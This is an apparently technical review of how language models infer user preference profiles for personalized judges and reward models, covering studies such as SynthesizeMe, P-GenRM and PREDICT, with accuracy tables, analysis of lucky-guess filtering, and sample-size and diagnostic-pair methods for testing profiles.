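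Raw records of users' past queries made the models less accurate. Results were better when a separate model first turned the records into a list of likely needs. Ma and colleagues also trained several personalized reward models with and without user information. The user information improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for models based on Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 5 of 15 for those based on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

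### How SynthesizeMe infers a profile

SynthesizeMe provides a more direct test because it uses real choices from Arena and PRISM. Ryan and colleagues designed it to work in three steps:

1. A language model looks at one of the user's past pairs without knowing which answer the user chose. It explains which one the user might prefer and why, then makes a guess. The method discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. It repeats this process ten times on random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict a few other past choices, called validation pairs.
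2. The model writes a profile from the surviving explanations and the choices they explain.
3. With the profile in view, the model explains past choices again. The method selects the most helpful ones, again by accuracy on the validation pairs, to show the judge as examples.

Ryan and colleagues then tested the profile and the examples separately. The same model wrote the profile and acted as judge.

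| What the judge read | Arena: 3B | Arena: 8B | Arena: 70B | PRISM: 3B | PRISM: 8B | PRISM: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 57.4 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Profile, improved instruction | 54.8 | 59.2 | – | 52.2 | 55.0 | – |
| Example choices | 53.2 | 55.1 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Profile and examples | 52.5 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 51.5 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
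| Profile and examples, improved instruction | 54.8 | 61.6 | – | 52.1 | 55.2 | – |

*Share of held-out choices that three Llama models forecast correctly, in %. The improved instruction for writing profiles came from the 70B model.*

The profile did not help the largest model. On PRISM, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 53.8% of choices correctly with the profile and 54.4% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Example choices alone raised its accuracy to 57.8%, and adding the profile to them lowered it slightly. The examples also helped on Arena, and the profile again did not. The examples included the model's explanations as well as the choices, so this is not purely a comparison between a written profile and raw choices.

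Profiles did help Llama 3.1 8B. With the improved instruction, they raised its accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on Arena and 2.2 on PRISM. When the model already had examples, profiles added 6.5 points on Arena but almost nothing on PRISM.

These gains may not have come from information about the individual. The comparison includes no foil profiles. When Ryan and colleagues compared profiles with what PRISM's participants had said they wanted, the 8B model's profiles matched their own user only slightly more often than a random user. The 70B model's profiles were more specific to their users but didn't improve its forecasts.

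Other kinds of text about the user also helped the smaller models. A running list of facts about the user, imitating ChatGPT's memory, raised the 8B model's accuracy on Arena from 53.7% to 58.1%. Demographic details raised the 3B model's accuracy on PRISM from 51.7% to 55.0%. Neither made much difference to the 70B model. Perhaps almost any description leads a weaker judge to reason more carefully about what people like in general. Only a test that gives the judge a different user's profile could show whether that happened here.

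Ryan and colleagues also tested SynthesizeMe with seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, by at most about three points. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena. These results don't separate the effect of the profiles from that of the examples.

All these gains are small compared with what a model can learn about people in general. A 70B reward model trained on thousands of choices by many users, with no personalization, was right 71.5% of the time on Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding profiles raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on each.

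### Explanations that survive by luck

SynthesizeMe's first step is meant to keep good explanations and discard bad ones. But the model has no information about the user at that stage, and Ryan and colleagues describe its reasoning as "purely speculation", so a correct guess is weak evidence that the explanation behind it is right.

A simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose the model knows the answer for a share k of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. Its accuracy is then

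a = k + (1 − k)/2.

Without a profile, these models reach roughly a = 54%, which gives k = 8%. Out of 100 pairs, the model answers 8 correctly without guessing, guesses 46 correctly and guesses 46 wrong. The filter keeps the explanations for the 54 correct answers, 46 of which (85%) were lucky guesses. In general, the share of lucky guesses is (1 − a)/a, which falls to 33% for a model that is right 75% of the time.

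This assumes that the model either can identify the right answer or guesses at random. A real model more likely favors one answer slightly on many pairs, so its correct answers can't be clearly divided into known answers and lucky guesses. The 85% also isn't the share of false explanations, because a lucky guess may come with the right reason by accident, and a model may identify the better answer but give the wrong reason for this person's choice.

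The validation pairs provide a second check, but an Arena user typically has only about five choices left for the whole procedure. A useless set of explanations has a 25% chance of getting two validation pairs right, so the chance that at least one of ten independent sets does so is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. With five validation pairs, the chance that at least one set gets them all right would fall to 27%. The real chances are probably somewhat lower because the ten sets in SynthesizeMe aren't independent. They come from the same model and overlapping choices.

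This means that a profile can contain many reasons that passed both checks by chance. It does not inflate the accuracy figures in the table, because the held-out choices are not used in the selection.

### Results with stronger or specially trained models

Later studies report larger gains, though often with more information than a choice history. *P-GenRM*, by Zhang and colleagues, first tested a prompt that has a model describe the user and write a scoring rubric before comparing two answers. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 64.5% to 69.1% on Arena and from 56.3% to 63.9% on PRISM. SynthesizeMe raised it to 67.7% and 58.5%. But the *P-GenRM* prompt can also include the response style users said they wanted and their ratings of how much qualities such as factuality mattered. PRISM contains both, so part of the gain there may come from what people said about themselves.

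A smaller test on a sample of PRISM separated these sources. With no information about the user, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. Adding a profile that o3 had inferred raised this to 64.0%, about the same as adding the user's own statement of what they wanted from an AI system (64.2%). Combining the profile, the statement and the ratings gave 66.2%. The three gains were mostly additive, which suggests that the profile contained some information the user hadn't provided directly. The test had no foil, and Zhang and colleagues don't give margins of error for it.

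They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write these descriptions and rubrics. The resulting reward model, P-GenRM, reached 72.7% on Arena and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for an 8B reward model trained without personalization.

One comparison comes close to a foil test. P-GenRM can judge an answer several times, each time with a new description and rubric, and average the scores. When it used eight descriptions of the actual user, its accuracy was 73.6% on Arena and 65.8% on PRISM. When it used the eight most similar other users instead, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%. This is good evidence that the model uses information specific to the person, especially because similar users make a stricter foil than random ones. But the swap changed the choice history as well as the description, so the model may have relied on the past choices rather than the description.

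P-GenRM needs few past choices per user. Its accuracy on Arena was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. By the earlier counting argument, 25 of 200 irrelevant reasons would fit three choices perfectly, so the model must also be using what it learned in training about other people's preferences to decide which reasons are likely.

Training was also the deciding factor in a study of simulated celebrities. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4 choose the answers that each of 50 famous people would prefer. Human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. Zephyr-7B (a small open model) and GPT-4 then each inferred profiles from a few of these choices without being given the person's name.

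Some of the profiles were pure invention. From four choices attributed to the actor Ian McKellen, Zephyr described "Sarah Johnson", a writer and historian who takes part in historical re-enactments. GPT-4 inferred an older, possibly retired vegetarian with an interest in botany. Tang and colleagues measured how much the wording of each profile overlapped with a reference description written with the person's name. Zephyr's profiles scored 0.23 on average against the right person's description and 0.22 against a random one. GPT-4's scored 0.29 and 0.26.

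Tang and colleagues then had Zephyr answer questions with and without GPT-4's profile of the person asking. GPT-4, again playing that person, chose the answers written without the profile 55% of the time. After Zephyr was trained on profiles and choices from other celebrities, GPT-4 chose the answers written with the profile 68% of the time, so Zephyr had learned something about using profiles that carried over to new people. However, GPT-4 supplied the preferences and profiles and also judged the answers, and real people may not agree with it.

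Two other studies had different results on whether a profile is better than the records behind it. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) trained a system to predict which arguments would persuade a given person. Generated profiles worked substantially better than raw history, and adding more raw records sometimes reduced accuracy. A profile may help most when the history is long and full of irrelevant material. SynthesizeMe's users, by contrast, had made only a few choices, so a judge could read them directly.

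*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found almost no benefit from using SynthesizeMe to select one of 64 candidate texts for each user. It scored each selected text by how closely its wording matched a reference text. The judge achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over random selection, and a judge without the profile did no worse. Because this test measures similarity of wording rather than preference, a judge could choose a text the user would like and still score badly.

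The results from Ma, Tang and Zhang and their colleagues suggest that how well a profile predicts choices depends heavily on the model that reads it. If a profile doesn't improve an untrained judge's predictions, the problem may be the judge. A trained judge is more likely to make good use of the profile, but its accuracy also reflects what it learned about people in general, so comparing the profile with a foil becomes even more important.

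### How many choices a verdict requires

Most of the gains above are five percentage points or less, and it takes a lot of data to distinguish such a gain from luck. Suppose a profile allows a judge to forecast 55% of choices correctly, and researchers want to rule out coin-flipping. With a one-sided test at the 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they need

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 620 choices.

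A two-sided test, which also allows for profiles that make forecasts worse, needs about 780.

No user in these collections has close to that many held-out choices. The median PRISM user has about seven. With seven, only a perfect score would be significant, because random guessing gets at least six right 6% of the time. Even a profile that predicts 80% of choices correctly would get all seven right only 21% of the time. The median Arena user has two held-out choices, and random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

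Even a whole benchmark can be too small. The percentages that Ryan and colleagues report for Arena are consistent with about 280 held-out choices, less than half the number needed to detect a five-point difference from chance. Their margins of error are narrower for LLM judges than for trained reward models, by the amount expected if each choice was counted twice, once for each order of the answers. If so, the true margins on Arena are closer to six points than four, and the apparent gain from the 8B model's profiles is less certain than the reported margins imply.

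Comparing two profiles on the same choices is more efficient, because only the pairs on which their forecasts differ provide information about which profile predicts better. Suppose a person's own profile and a foil lead to different forecasts on 20% of pairs, and the person's own profile is right on 62.5% of those. Its overall advantage is 0.2 × (62.5% − 37.5%) = 5 points. Detecting this advantage takes about 97 pairs on which the forecasts differ, or roughly 480 unselected pairs. If researchers can find the differing pairs in advance, they need to show people only about 97.

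### Testing one reason at a time

Held-out accuracy measures a whole profile, which may contain one true reason and four false ones. Deleting a claim and measuring accuracy again tests that claim individually, but can miss its effect when another claim is correlated with it. For example, if a profile lists brevity and decisive advice as things someone values, and the shorter answer is usually the decisive one, deleting either claim will barely change the predictions.

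*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) splits a profile into separate preferences and checks each one against several examples of the user's behaviour. A language model scores each example from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it). The method drops a preference if its average score across at least two examples is below 0.25.

The check was tested on simulated users in a simple game, in which an agent collects coloured objects that the user likes, and on two writing tasks. It improved results by 7.0 points in the game and by 1.6 and 5.2 points in the writing tasks, on a scale where 0 is the result with no profile and 100 is the result with the user's true preferences. These gains are no larger than the typical variation between runs, so the evidence that the check helps is weak.

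PREDICT's check also uses past behaviour, so it can remove reasons that fit one example by luck but not reasons that always occur together. In the running example, Profile A (brevity), Profile B (decisive advice) and Profile C (clear layout) would each get the highest score on all five choices.

To separate them, researchers have to construct new pairs in which the reasons favour different answers, then ask the person to choose.

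| New pair | Profile A: brevity | Profile B: decisive advice | Profile C: clear layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and hedged, or long and decisive (both in prose) | Short | Long | No forecast |
| Short prose, or a long list (equally decisive) | Prose | No forecast | List |
| Decisive prose, or a hedged list (equal length) | No forecast | Prose | List |

*Forecasts for three kinds of diagnostic pair.*

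Someone who cares only about decisive advice should usually pick the long answer from the first kind of pair, each answer about half the time from the second, and the prose from the third. Neither of the other profiles predicts this pattern.

This takes far fewer choices than measuring overall accuracy. Suppose people follow their real reason 80% of the time. Each time the person picks the long, decisive answer over the short, hedged one, the odds favouring Profile B over Profile A increase by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each time they pick the short answer, the odds fall by the same factor. If the person picks the decisive answer in five of seven pairs, the odds favouring Profile B increase by a factor of 4³ = 64. Seven such pairs would identify the right one of these two reasons 97% of the time.

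The pairs are hard to write because the person may choose an answer for a reason that none of the profiles mentions. For example, a longer answer usually contains more information, and a hedged one may seem more honest. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several topics and several versions of each answer. They should also avoid showing the person the profile first, since it could influence the choices.

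Vaccaro, Friday and Zaghi's study of pupils used similar pairs of science texts to write the profiles, not to test them. Testing the profiles would require several new pairs for each claim.

### Right forecasts from wrong reasons

Even a profile that beats both baselines may give the wrong reasons. In one of the writing tasks in *PREDICT*, a simulated user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, but the inferred preferences were to use hashtags for emphasis, add emojis and choose attention-grabbing phrases. Text that follows these preferences looks much like a tweet, so the preferences would predict this user's choices well as long as tweets were among the options. They would fail on a choice between a plain tweet and a long essay full of emojis.

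Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues knew each user's true preferences in the object-collecting game, so their results show how far accuracy and faithfulness can diverge. They divided the number of preferences that appeared in both the true and inferred lists by the number that appeared in either, and the average was only 0.49. Yet an agent that followed the inferred preferences achieved 69% of the improvement that the true ones would have brought. Many of the errors evidently didn't matter for the objects the agent encountered.

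A false or incomplete profile can predict behaviour better than a true one. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) inferred profiles from how people browsed the web and found that they predicted behaviour at least as well as profiles based on facts about the users. It attributes this partly to format, since the inferred profiles described particular decisions, which a model can apply to the next step more easily than the general traits summarized in the factual profiles. Comparing two profiles by predictive accuracy may therefore show which is easier for a model to use rather than which is more faithful.

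To guard against this, researchers can write every profile in the same format and at the same length. They can also test each profile on choices where the usual correlations between features don't hold, as in the diagnostic pairs.

### Estimating how many profiles fail

These studies report average accuracy, not the share of profiles that fit past choices but fail on new ones. The same average gain can result from very different shares. With the improved instruction, profiles raised the 8B model's accuracy on PRISM by about two points. If each useful profile raises accuracy by ten points and the rest have no effect, about a fifth of the profiles are useful. If each useful profile adds five points, over 40% are. The 70B model's average gain of roughly zero could mean that none of its profiles helped, or that gains from good profiles offset losses from misleading ones.

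Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM's users into groups with similar preferences and measured P-GenRM's accuracy in each. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone could explain this spread, because the median group had only 105 test cases, and in groups of that size chance would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. These results are therefore no evidence that the method works for some groups and fails for others, though accuracy could still vary between individuals within a group.

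With enough people, researchers could estimate how much profiles vary in usefulness from only two held-out choices per person. They would score each choice +1 if the profile corrected the judge's forecast, −1 if it made a correct forecast wrong and 0 if it made no difference. The covariance between people's first and second scores estimates this variation. It would be around zero if all profiles were equally useful, and positive if some were informative while others only rationalized past choices. The two choices should come from separate conversations. Otherwise, a profile might appear useful only because both choices concerned the same topic.
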